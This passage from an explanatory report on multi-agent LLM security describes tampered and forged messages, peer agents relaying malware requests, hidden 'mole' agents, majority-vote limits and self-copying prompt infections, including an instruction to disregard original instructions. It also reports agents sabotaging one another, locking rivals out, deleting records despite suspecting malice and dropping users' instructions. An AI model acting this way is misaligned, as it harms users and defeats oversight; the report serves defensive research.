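| Tree | 40.7 | 57.9 | 48.7 | 1.4 |
| Complete graph | 43.9 | 83.7 | 68.2 | 26.6 |
| Random | 51.5 | 78.2 | 52.4 | 3.1 |

The GPT-4o figures are for biology only, while the Gemma figures cover a range of science and mathematics questions. Elsewhere in their paper, He and colleagues give the Camel figures for the tree and the complete graph the other way round, so the matching order in Camel is uncertain. Lun and colleagues counted any wrong answer caused by the manipulation as a successful attack and regard their absolute rates as only indicative. Even so, the reversal in AutoGen makes it unsafe to call any topology secure. With the same model, the tree was 41 times as vulnerable in AutoGen as in Camel, so the software that passes the messages probably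 matters as much as the shape of the graph.

### Ranking the channels to protect

If topology alone is a poor guide, a company has to find out which channels matter in its own group of agents. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without attack data. It treats a two-way link between two agents as two one-way channels and scores each channel on eight measures.

Six of the measures come from the graph. Three raise a channel's score: the share of shortest paths that use it, how long a detour around it would be, and whether any detour exists. The other three lower the score when the sender and receiver have many connections, since well-connected agents can check one source against another. The last two measure how much the group's accuracy on harmless tasks drops, first when the channel is removed and then when it is restored but carries only empty filler.

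MESA ranks the channels from 0 to 1 on each measure, reverses the three measures on which a high value means less risk, and takes the average:

MESA(*e*) = (1/|*F*|) Σ *r̃*_f(*e*), summed over every measure *f* in *F*

Here *e* is a channel, *F* is the set of measures (|*F*| = 8), and *r̃*_f(*e*) is the channel's rank on measure *f* after any reversal. The purchasing team's star has eight one-way channels, each the only direct route to or from one of the outer agents. The channels therefore tie overall on the graph measures, and their ranking depends entirely on the two tests with harmless tasks.

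To check the ranking, Li and colleagues corrupted one channel at a time and counted how often the group failed a task it normally got right. Their main scenario was a customer service team in which each agent held different facts. The most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. When limited to 10% of channels, MESA's choices covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for random choices and 39.6% for the best possible choices, which were selected using the attack results.

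They then placed a detector on the selected channels to check whether the receiver's other evidence supported each message. Protecting the top 20% of channels prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for a random 20%. Protecting every channel prevented only 34.0%, and it lowered accuracy on harmless tasks to 90.9%, from 93.3% with MESA's selection. Good placement reduces the number of channels that need monitoring, but this detector failed to prevent about two-thirds of attacks even when it covered every channel.

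The ranking also helps an attacker who learns it. In a test on three sparse topologies, the defender protected the two highest-ranked channels and the attacker corrupted three. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker chose the top three channels, and 58.3% of the time when the attacker knew which channels were protected and avoided them. When the defender instead protected two of the top four, chosen at random before each run, that rate fell only to 47.8%.

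MESA's rankings also agreed fairly well with attack results when the researchers rebuilt the customer service team in LangGraph. The rank correlation was 0.71 with one model and 0.86 with another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The main ranking tests used small open models and only 20 customer service tasks, and the method helps less when all the agents have the same information. MESA ranks only messages, so the company would have to protect the purchasing team's case file separately.

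### Forged senders and misplaced trust

An attacker can forge messages without intercepting any if agents trust every sender that claims to belong to the swarm. Ordinary distributed software usually establishes identity with cryptographic keys. Hossain and colleagues note that agents often rely instead on the conversation and on role descriptions, which an attacker can imitate. If the payer's software adds every incoming message to the payer's context without checking the source, a message that begins with the coordinator's name may pass as an order from the coordinator.

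Agents may also trust another legitimate agent too much. In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) used a document containing a hidden instruction to install malware. One agent read the document and passed the request to another, which could run commands on the computer. The researchers also gave the malicious text to a single agent, either directly or in a document it retrieved.

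An earlier version of the paper reports that 82.4% of models ran the malware at a peer agent's request, and a later version reports 100%:

| How the request arrived | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 7 of 17 models (41.2%) | 17 of 18 models (94.4%) |
| In a retrieved document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| From a peer agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

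The researchers dropped one model and added two, but the change to the test matters more. In the later version, they tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. The earlier version used essentially one prompt, apparently the combination that later proved weakest in the direct test. The rise to 100% therefore mainly reflects a more persistent attacker. That figure is the share of models that were vulnerable, so it does not mean that every attempt worked.

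The later results weaken the paper's best-known conclusion, that models obey other agents when they would refuse a person. In that version, only one model's results differed between the direct and peer routes. In the earlier direct test, the researchers asked the model to judge whether the text was malicious before acting on it. They did not ask this in the peer test, which could explain part of the gap. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. Some newer ones may be more careful. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in AE Studio's forum trials, although these came from strangers.

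Limiting the second agent's tools helped, but only when the limit was tight. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool that could only test a network connection. The peer attack then failed because the second agent extracted the address it needed and ignored the rest. The attack succeeded on all three models when the tool was a file search that could also start other programs. So in the purchasing team, a payer whose tool pays only approved suppliers would be much safer than one with general access to the bank's systems.

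Better identification would not have stopped this attack. The request really did come from a colleague, which had itself read a poisoned document.

### What a signature proves

The sender's software computes a digital signature from the exact text of a message and a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Ordinary code, rather than the model, has to do both the signing and the checking. If the private key were in the model's context, an attacker might trick the model into revealing it. A claim in a message that someone has verified the signature is also not proof that they have.

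Suppose the invoice reader's software signs each account number it enters in the case file, and the payer's software checks the signature before the payer sees the entry:

| Event | Signature check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes one digit on the way | Fails | The software rejects the entry |
| An outsider signs a new entry with a different key | Fails | The software rejects the entry |
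| Someone resends a genuine entry from an old case | Passes, unless the signed text includes the case number | The payer may use an outdated account |
| The invoice reader copies a false number from a forged invoice | Passes | The payer pays the thief |
| A compromised invoice reader enters the thief's number | Passes | The payer pays the thief |

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested what signing messages does and does not prevent. In the experiment, a coordinating agent turns a user's request into a list of requirements, which a relay passes to two workers and to an agent that makes the final decision. Code then checks the decision against the list. When the relay changed a requirement in an unsigned list, in 79.2% of runs the group went ahead with a decision that broke the user's requirements, because the code checked it against the forged list. This never happened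 when the lists were signed.

Even with a signed list, however, no run with a dishonest relay succeeded. The group stopped without a decision in 97.9% of these runs and failed for other reasons in the rest. An interceptor who cannot forge an entry can still spoil it, so in the purchasing team the thief would get nothing, but the supplier would also go unpaid.

The researchers then added one adversarial line before the coordinating agent wrote its list and the software signed it. Decisions that broke the user's requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% with Gemma 4 12B. In each of these cases, the list was already wrong when the software signed it.

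Extra checks before signing blocked all of these attacks, but they also blocked 11.1% to 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues call this a best case because they wrote the checks using the same fixed attack wording. Comparing a supplier's account number with an independent register would be simpler and probably more reliable, but no such register exists for many of the facts agents exchange.

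Attackers may also steal a signing key. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this case with four agents. They credit a permission policy, which limits what each agent may do, with containing an attacker who had the key. A payment agent that can send money only to registered accounts has the same kind of protection, no matter who signs its instructions.

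### Messages that pass through a gateway

Many companies rely on TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, to protect messages, but TLS protects only a single connection. If agents communicate through a gateway or message broker, the connection ends there, and that intermediary can read and change the text before sending it on over a new connection. A signature on the message itself stays with it through each connection, so the recipient can check whether the text was changed.

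Lun and colleagues designed MIRROR for companies that do not want to manage signing keys. The sender's software uses an odd number of separate routes, such as five gateways. With five, three carry the message and a digest, a short fingerprint computed from its text, and the other two carry only the digest. The recipient accepts the message if the digests from at least three routes match. In tests with five routes, every attack failed when the attacker controlled two routes and succeeded when the attacker controlled three, as the design implies.

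MIRROR's protection depends on the routes being independent. Five routes through one provider protect no better than one, because whoever controls the provider controls all five. Lun and colleagues ran every route over the same underlying system, so they have not shown that companies can find independent routes. MIRROR also gives no protection if the sender is compromised. The researchers recommend signatures for companies that already have a way to manage keys.

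Another option is to have a second language model judge each message. In tests, this stopped most attacks, but it blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs and used 35 times as many tokens in MetaGPT.

### What current standards require

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and delegate tasks. Each agent that offers a service publishes an agent card, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines as a document that gives the agent's identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. Agents write their own cards, and *A2ABreak* (2026) describes the card as the sole basis for trust in everything that follows.

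Version 1.0 requires some protections and leaves others optional:

| Protection | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| HTTPS, which runs over TLS, in production | Required |
| Authenticating each request as the card specifies | Required |
| Listing any authentication method on the card | Optional |
| Signing the card | Optional |
| Checking a card's signature if it has one | Recommended |
| Signing messages and results | No field for it |

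*A2A Protocol*, a third-party summary, quotes the rule that a server must authenticate every request, while *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes authentication as optional. Both can be right, because a server must enforce any authentication its card declares, but the card doesn't have to declare any. Chen and colleagues note that the standard defines no integrity fields for messages or results. Companies can add their own signatures, but both sides would have to agree on a format.

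Signing a card guards against someone replacing it with one that sends requests to another address. According to AG2's documentation on *card signing*, TLS authenticates only a connection, whereas the signature stays with the card when someone stores it or passes it on through a registry. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signing software first puts the card into a standard form, so differences in spacing or field order do not affect the result. The recipient's software then looks up the public key and checks the signature.

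An attacker can sign a forged agent card with their own key, and the signature will pass verification if the recipient accepts any key. API7's *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore advises operators to decide which signers they accept and how to handle revoked keys. Even a card from a trusted signer can exaggerate what the agent does.

If the company rented its supplier checker from a vendor over A2A, HTTPS would protect the connection and a signed card could show who published the agent's details. Neither would give the checker's verdict a signature that the company could verify after the text had passed through a gateway or been stored in the case file.

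Chen and colleagues describe AP2, a payment protocol in which signed credentials record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. They also cite an attack by Louck and colleagues in which text in product descriptions led shopping agents to make purchases the user had not intended, although the signatures on those purchases were valid.

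## How a dishonest member distorts shared data and group decisions

A compromised agent can mislead its group without intercepting or forging anything, because the other agents expect it to report findings, give opinions and edit shared files. A digital signature on a harmful message only confirms that the agent sent it. Groups can defend themselves by having agents review one another's work or vote. Voting works best when members make mistakes independently, but language models often make the same ones.

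### Four ways to mislead a group

A dishonest agent can state something false, leave out something important, argue for a worse but plausible option, or overwrite another agent's work. These are examples from the purchasing team:

| Act | Example | How someone could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a falsehood | The invoice reader enters a thief's account number | Compare the entry with the invoice |
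| Leaving something out | The supplier checker learns that a supplier is nearly bankrupt and doesn't report it | Repeat the search |
| Steering | The supplier checker recommends an expensive supplier as the "safer" choice | Score the options on criteria set beforehand |
| Overwriting | The ledger keeper replaces the supplier checker's verdict in the case file | Read the file's version history, if the software keeps one |

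Omission and steering are harder to detect than the other two, because an omission leaves no text to inspect and an agent can steer a group using only true statements.

### How often a compromised agent succeeds

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests groups of four agents with different jobs in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. The benchmark has 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks. In half of the attack cases, the researchers compromise one or more agents by adding malicious instructions to their system prompts. "Byzantine" agents produce wrong or nonsensical output or misuse their tools. Contradicting agents have similar jobs and give conflicting information to derail the task. Colluding agents work together towards a harmful goal.

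The researchers ran the cases on ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B, all released by 2025. These are the attack success rates in AutoGen, in percent, averaged over the ten models:

| Attack | Central coordinator | Fixed order of turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine agent | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Contradicting agents | 10 | 23 | 14 |
| Colluding agents | 4 | 13 | 3 |

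The Byzantine agent's success rate ranged from 20% to 70% across models and arrangements, with each rate based on 50 cases. Collusion appears much less dangerous, partly because the score dropped when only one of the two colluding agents completed its harmful task, which happened often.

Agents refused in at most 8% of cases in any of these tests. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the agents complied but did not complete the task, so more capable agents might do more harm. In one case, an agent noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious and then deleted them. The scores do not separate what a compromised agent did alone from what it got honest agents to do.

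### Hidden intentions

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied agents that appear cooperative while following secret instructions. They gave one randomly chosen member of each group one of four strategies:

- It presents an invented fact as established knowledge.
- It keeps arguing for an inferior solution that is hard to refute.
- It gradually shifts the discussion to a different question.
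- It delays the group with unnecessary checks and details.

All the agents ran GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and answered 100 questions from each of six sets. These are some results for groups whose members discussed the questions as equals and voted:

| Strategy | General knowledge, % correct | School maths, % correct | Programming, % correct | Tokens per programming task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
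| No hidden agent | 85 | 96 | 84 | 5,879 |
| Invented fact | 76 | 67 | 55 | 5,991 |
| Inferior solution | 73 | 85 | 74 | 6,086 |
| Different question | 79 | 89 | 51 | 6,187 |
| Delay | 83 | 95 | 77 | 8,520 |

The reported margins of error are as large as five points, so small differences mean little. The largest losses were in programming, where inventing a fact lowered scores by 29 points and shifting to a different question lowered them by 33. In one example of an invented fact, the hidden agent recommended a nonexistent software library, and the other agents built their program on it.

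Delay had little effect on accuracy but raised token use by 45% in the programming tasks. The increase ranged from 15% to 83% across all the question sets and group structures. A company that monitored only the quality of the answers would miss this increase.

Invented facts cut the programming score of groups with a coordinator by only 11 points, but these groups started at 72%, so they ended just six points ahead of the groups of equals. In layered groups, a top agent divides the task and a bottom agent checks the results. Xie and colleagues describe these groups as the most robust, but their own figures partly contradict this. Shifting the question cut the layered group's maths score from 94% to 69%, while the score among equals fell from 96% to 89%.

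The researchers also built a detector that estimates each agent's personality traits from its messages and questions agents whose traits seem to change. Its F1 score was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the hidden strategies, and above 0.89 for two undisguised attacks in groups with a coordinator. Delay was the hardest to detect, and the detector caught only 56% of the delaying agents in groups of equals.

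Removing an agent can also hurt the group. When Xie and colleagues removed the agent that argued for inferior solutions, accuracy rose by about ten points in several settings but fell in programming, possibly because the group lost an agent that also did useful work. Reminding the agent of its proper role raised programming accuracy by two to four points.

Newer models can be better at noticing lies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose between options, such as two routes, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could find the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. This defence requires several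 sources that cover the same facts. In the purchasing team, only the invoice reader sees the invoice, so the other agents have nothing to compare its report with.

### Leaving facts out

Anthropic also tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. Nobody told any agent to deceive the others. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

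Honest agents therefore often fail to share important facts, or to argue for them when the other agents seem to agree on something else, so a dishonest agent could withhold a fact without standing out. The company could require the supplier checker to fill in a form with a field for each kind of risk. This would reduce accidental omissions, but a dishonest agent could still write "none found", and a second agent would have to search the same sources to catch the lie.

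Making agents more sceptical would help them resist a lying scout, but it could also lead them to dismiss the one agent that holds the decisive fact.

### Overwriting shared work

Agents can sabotage one another even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a shared server and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Behaviour the company had seen in real use inspired the design. The researchers ran 120 four-hour trials per model.

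All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging those agents. Agents disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down rival programs and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Some trials ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In other trials, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions and agreed to a truce. They sometimes apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

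With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, whereas most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some trials one agent locked out the others before restoring their access. In several trials, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers then gave up their users' instructions, even though only the users should have chosen between the languages.

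In this experiment, each agent tried to follow its instructions, and the harm came from conflicting instructions and from access that let agents interfere with one another. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that training could make agents prioritize finishing so strongly that small mistakes cause conflict even in supposedly cooperative settings. In the purchasing team, one manager might tell the supplier checker to block a supplier while another tells the payer to pay that supplier's invoices on time. If both agents could edit the whole case file, each might keep reversing the other's entries. The company could prevent this by letting each agent edit only its own fields and sending conflicts to a person.

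### Group structure and reviewers

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how much one faulty agent harms groups with different structures. They tested six existing systems, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, maths, translation and text evaluation. They introduced errors either by rewriting an agent's role description so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes directly into its messages.

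On average, performance fell by 23.7% in linear groups, 10.5% in flat groups where agents talk both ways, and 5.5% in hierarchical groups. The researchers think hierarchies did best because a higher-level agent sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. In their conclusion, they report larger losses for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. They also tested only two systems per structure, which differed in their roles and prompts, so the advantage may come from having an agent that judges answers rather than from how the agents are connected.

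A judge helps only if it is honest and has something to compare. In two of the systems, Huang and colleagues also corrupted the agents that assign the work, and this did more damage than corrupting the agents that carry it out. In MetaGPT, programming accuracy was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. The purchasing team has a coordinator but no second invoice reader, so its star structure gives it little of the protection found in the study.

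Huang and colleagues then tested two kinds of reviewer. The "Challenger" method adds an instruction to every agent's role to question the work it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads and corrects all messages. These are the results for a linear team of an analyst, a programmer and a tester, in percent of programming tasks solved:

| Condition | No reviewer | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
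|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty role description | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted in messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With a faulty role description, the two methods together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. Programs suit this kind of review because a reviewer can find many mistakes by reading the code. A reviewer can't tell whether a supplier's account number is wrong just by reading it, so an Inspector without the invoice would have little basis for correcting it. An Inspector would also be a valuable target for an attacker because it reads every message and can change it.

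An agent's description of its own work can mislead reviewers. In one example, the agents noticed a bug in a program but accepted the same faulty code after someone added a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

### What a majority vote can achieve

Suppose five agents vote on whether a supplier is genuine. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three agents are right. If *k* is the number of correct votes, the probability is

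Σ C(5, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁵⁻ᵏ for *k* = 3, 4, 5 = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of five. Voting raises accuracy from 80% to 94.2%.

Now suppose one agent always votes for the wrong answer. At least three of the four honest agents must then be right, which has a probability of

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.410 + 0.410 = 0.819

A single dishonest member therefore removes nearly all the benefit of voting, and accuracy falls to 81.9%. With two dishonest members, all three honest members must be right, and accuracy falls to 51.2%. With one dishonest member, adding two honest voters to make a group of seven would raise accuracy to 90.1%, provided the errors remained independent.

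### Why agents' votes are not independent

Agents that run the same model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Using different models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

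*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a correlated group is worth:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents count as about 1.7 independent votes, and even a huge group counts as only about two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also concludes that adding agents does not make a correlated vote steadily more reliable, and recommends examining the agents' reasoning as well as counting their answers.

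The next table shows how this affects the vote of five. In the middle row, a shared bias makes all the honest agents give the same answer half the time, and they answer independently otherwise. Each honest agent is still right 80% of the time. The figures are the percentage of correct majorities:

| Honest agents' answers | All honest | One always wrong | Two always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94.2 | 81.9 | 51.2 |
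| Identical half the time | 87.1 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| Always identical | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

When agents tend to give similar answers, voting helps less if everyone is honest. The similarity also makes it harder for two dishonest members to win the vote, because the honest votes split less often. But extra honest votes do not help when all the honest agents are wrong on the same question.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which model was right. The models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

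Persuasion also makes agents' votes depend on one another. In the calculation above, the dishonest agent controls only its own vote. If its arguments also lower each honest agent's accuracy from 80% to 70%, the majority is right only 65.2% of the time. More discussion gives the dishonest agent more chances to persuade the others. Xie and colleagues tested programming groups of equals that included an agent that shifted the question. Accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six, and it also fell as they added rounds of discussion. Having agents vote before they read one another's arguments would limit persuasion, but not errors they already share.

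Honest agents may also start copying a dishonest one's behaviour, which is a separate problem from losing a vote to it.

### The Byzantine generals problem

The classic result on Byzantine faults, in which a member may tell others different things, dates from 1982, when Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined a commander sending an order to several lieutenants, any of whom might be a traitor. The commander might be one too. A solution must meet two conditions:

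1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent.

Three members cannot meet these conditions if one may be a traitor and messages are unsigned. Suppose the coordinator tells the ledger keeper to approve a payment, but the payer says the coordinator told it to reject the payment. Either the coordinator gave different orders or the payer is lying, and the ledger keeper cannot tell which. It knows who sent each message it receives, but without signatures it cannot check what the coordinator sent to the payer.

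With four members, each of the three recipients can pass the order on to the other two and follow the majority of the three versions it then has. If one recipient lies, the honest ones still have two true copies. If the sender lies, the honest recipients all end up with the same three versions and make the same choice. In general, a group of *n* members can tolerate *f* dishonest ones only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

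Five agents can therefore tolerate one dishonest member, and tolerating two takes seven. The basic method also requires that every member can message every other. For other topologies, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites the further condition that the number of dishonest members, *f*, must be less than half the graph's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the group. A star has a connectivity of one, because removing the hub separates everyone else. The purchasing team has enough members to tolerate one dishonest agent, but its star topology does not meet the connectivity condition.

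Signatures relax the limit. Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is possible with any number of traitors if members sign their orders and nobody can forge an honest member's signature. If a commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants can prove the dishonesty by comparing the orders. The honest members still need a way to reach one another without going through a traitor, which the purchasing team lacks if its coordinator is dishonest.

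Agents can all agree on a false answer. Lamport and colleagues point out that if an input device is faulty, their method can only ensure that every processor uses the same value, which may be meaningless. If a dishonest invoice reader gives every agent a thief's account number instead of the real one, the protocol works correctly and all the agents agree on the wrong account.

### Can language-model agents reach agreement?

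The Byzantine result shows that suitable rules exist, but agents talking freely may not find them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on one of their starting numbers. Any of those numbers would do, and every agent was honest. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. For the larger model, mentioning that dishonest agents might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

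The researchers then added one to four dishonest agents to groups of eight honest ones. The success rate fell further, mostly because groups ran out of time before reaching a decision. They rarely settled on an invalid result. The dishonest agents had to send everyone the same message, which made it harder for them to disrupt the group.

A fixed rule in ordinary code can help a lot. In a similar game with small Llama agents from 2024, Anand and Pappas had the software remove the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them, where *f* is the number of dishonest agents to guard against. In one set of ten trials with two dishonest agents among 17, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100%. It also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of dishonest agents.

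But the dishonest agents in that test had instructions to push towards the extremes, and the filter removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by proposing values within the honest range. The method also works only for values with a meaningful middle. It could combine five estimates of a delivery time, but the middle one of five account numbers is no more likely to be genuine than the others.

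Other methods give more weight to agents that seem confident. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes one, CP-WBFT, which can ask agents how confident they are or estimate their confidence from a model's internal signals. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a dishonest agent claims complete confidence. They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, SAC, in which each agent judges the answers it receives, discards some of those it rates below its own, then revises its answer.

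Each group had four agents running a stronger model, two running a weaker one, and one dishonest agent. These are the average accuracies of the stronger agents when everyone could message everyone else:

| Task and stronger model | CP-WBFT, before and after discussion | SAC, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |

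Under CP-WBFT, a single lying agent caused the GPT-5 agents to abandon most of their correct answers. SAC prevented this, but discussion still did not improve the stronger agents' accuracy. The common-sense test used only 30 questions. SAC needs two extra model calls per agent in every round, and it assumes that the agents can judge the answers themselves. An agent can check a calculation by redoing it, but it can't recognise a false account number without another source.

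### Voting or checking the record

When a record of the fact exists, checking it is usually better than voting. Suppose all five members of the purchasing team vote on whether to accept an account number, but the four besides the invoice reader see only the case file. Their votes add almost no evidence, because they all depend on the same entry. Reading the original invoice would give them new information, and a separate register of suppliers would give them more:

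| Problem | Vote based on the case file | Check against the invoice | Check against the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice reader misreads a digit | Probably misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The invoice reader enters a thief's number | Probably misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| A thief sends a forged invoice | Probably misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

The table assumes that the register is correct and the checker is honest. If ordinary code compares the numbers, no argument from another agent can change the result. If a model has to read the number from a scanned invoice, two independent readings help because random misreadings rarely produce the same wrong number. A yes-or-no vote lacks this advantage because any two wrong agents give the same answer.

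Voting remains useful for questions that no record can settle, such as whether a supplier's explanation for a late delivery is believable. Such a vote would be more useful if the agents ran different models, read the original documents and answered before seeing one another's views. The company could also require a person's approval when the agents disagree, but a dishonest agent could then delay payments by objecting to each one.

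## How bad instructions and rule-breaking spread between agents

An agent that loses a vote to a dishonest colleague makes one bad decision. If it also takes over the colleague's behaviour, the group has a second compromised member, which can influence others in turn. Behaviour can spread through copied instructions, through imitation, or through subtle influence that involves no instruction. These are examples from the purchasing team:

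| Process | What the next agent reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copied instructions | Text that tells it what to do and to pass the text on | A supplier's website tells the supplier checker to approve the supplier and to repeat the request in its report |
| Imitation | Evidence that a colleague broke a rule | The ledger keeper sees the coordinator accept invented checks and starts inventing its own |
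| Subtle influence | Text with no malicious instruction or visible rule-breaking | Something in the checker's wording makes the coordinator slightly more likely to favour one supplier |

A filter can search messages for malicious instructions, but it has less to find when agents copy one another's behavior, and perhaps nothing when the influence is subtle.

### Instructions that copy themselves

An ordinary prompt injection affects only the agent that reads it, unless that agent happens to repeat it. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues built an AI worm that passed malicious prompts from one user's assistant to another's, for example by email. Lee and Tiwari applied the idea to agents within one group in *Prompt Infection* (2024), and Anderson traces research on this kind of spread back at least to that paper.

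Lee and Tiwari's malicious text has four parts: an instruction to disregard the agent's original instructions, a task for each agent that suits its role and tools, a running note of the data collected so far, and an instruction to include the whole text in the agent's output so that the next agent reads it too. One agent can then add private data to the note and another can send the data out, even if the second agent never reads anything from outside the group.

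Bad instructions spread easily in groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Lee and Tiwari had the software label each message that came from another agent, which substantially reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards.

Limiting the purchasing team's invoice reader to a few fixed fields would also stop a malicious invoice from spreading this way, because its text would have no room to copy itself.

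*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests a wider range of injection attacks, using 14 attack routes against a six-agent system. Four changes to the system's design reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Those figures combine all the routes, so they do not show how well the changes stop self-copying text in particular.

### Ideas that agents pass on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and goals that lead agents to persuade others once they adopt them. The researchers had a language model write candidate messages, measured how well each one spread, and had the model revise the best ones over several generations.

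In one test, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent's system prompt contained an idea, and that agent could only send direct messages. A judge model then read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the idea. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread among most of the models tested. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who had to pass the idea to the rest, the idea rarely spread beyond that colleague.

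The second test used longer chains. Two agents talked briefly, the software cleared their contexts, and any newly infected agent went on to meet another. The idea could survive only in stored instructions that outlast a run. If an infected agent meets *m* others and infects each with probability *p*, the expected number of new infections is

*R* = *m* × *p*

The infection grows as long as *R* is above 1, which requires *m* > 1/*p*. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured *p* for messages that asked agents to do something specific, such as save an advertisement to a file or delete a user's documents. Of the infected agents, 88% stored the message in a file that the software loads into the system prompt, and these agents infected the next one 55% of the time. The other 12% stored it elsewhere and succeeded 17% of the time. Together this gives

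*p* = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

so each infected agent would have to meet more than about two others. The calculation assumes that it keeps meeting uninfected agents and that nobody cleans up the files.

Broader ideas tended to change as they spread because each agent reworded them. One message about American dominance became a remark about depending on Linux computers. The messages that survived best contained instructions to copy them exactly, which makes them similar to Lee and Tiwari's attack.

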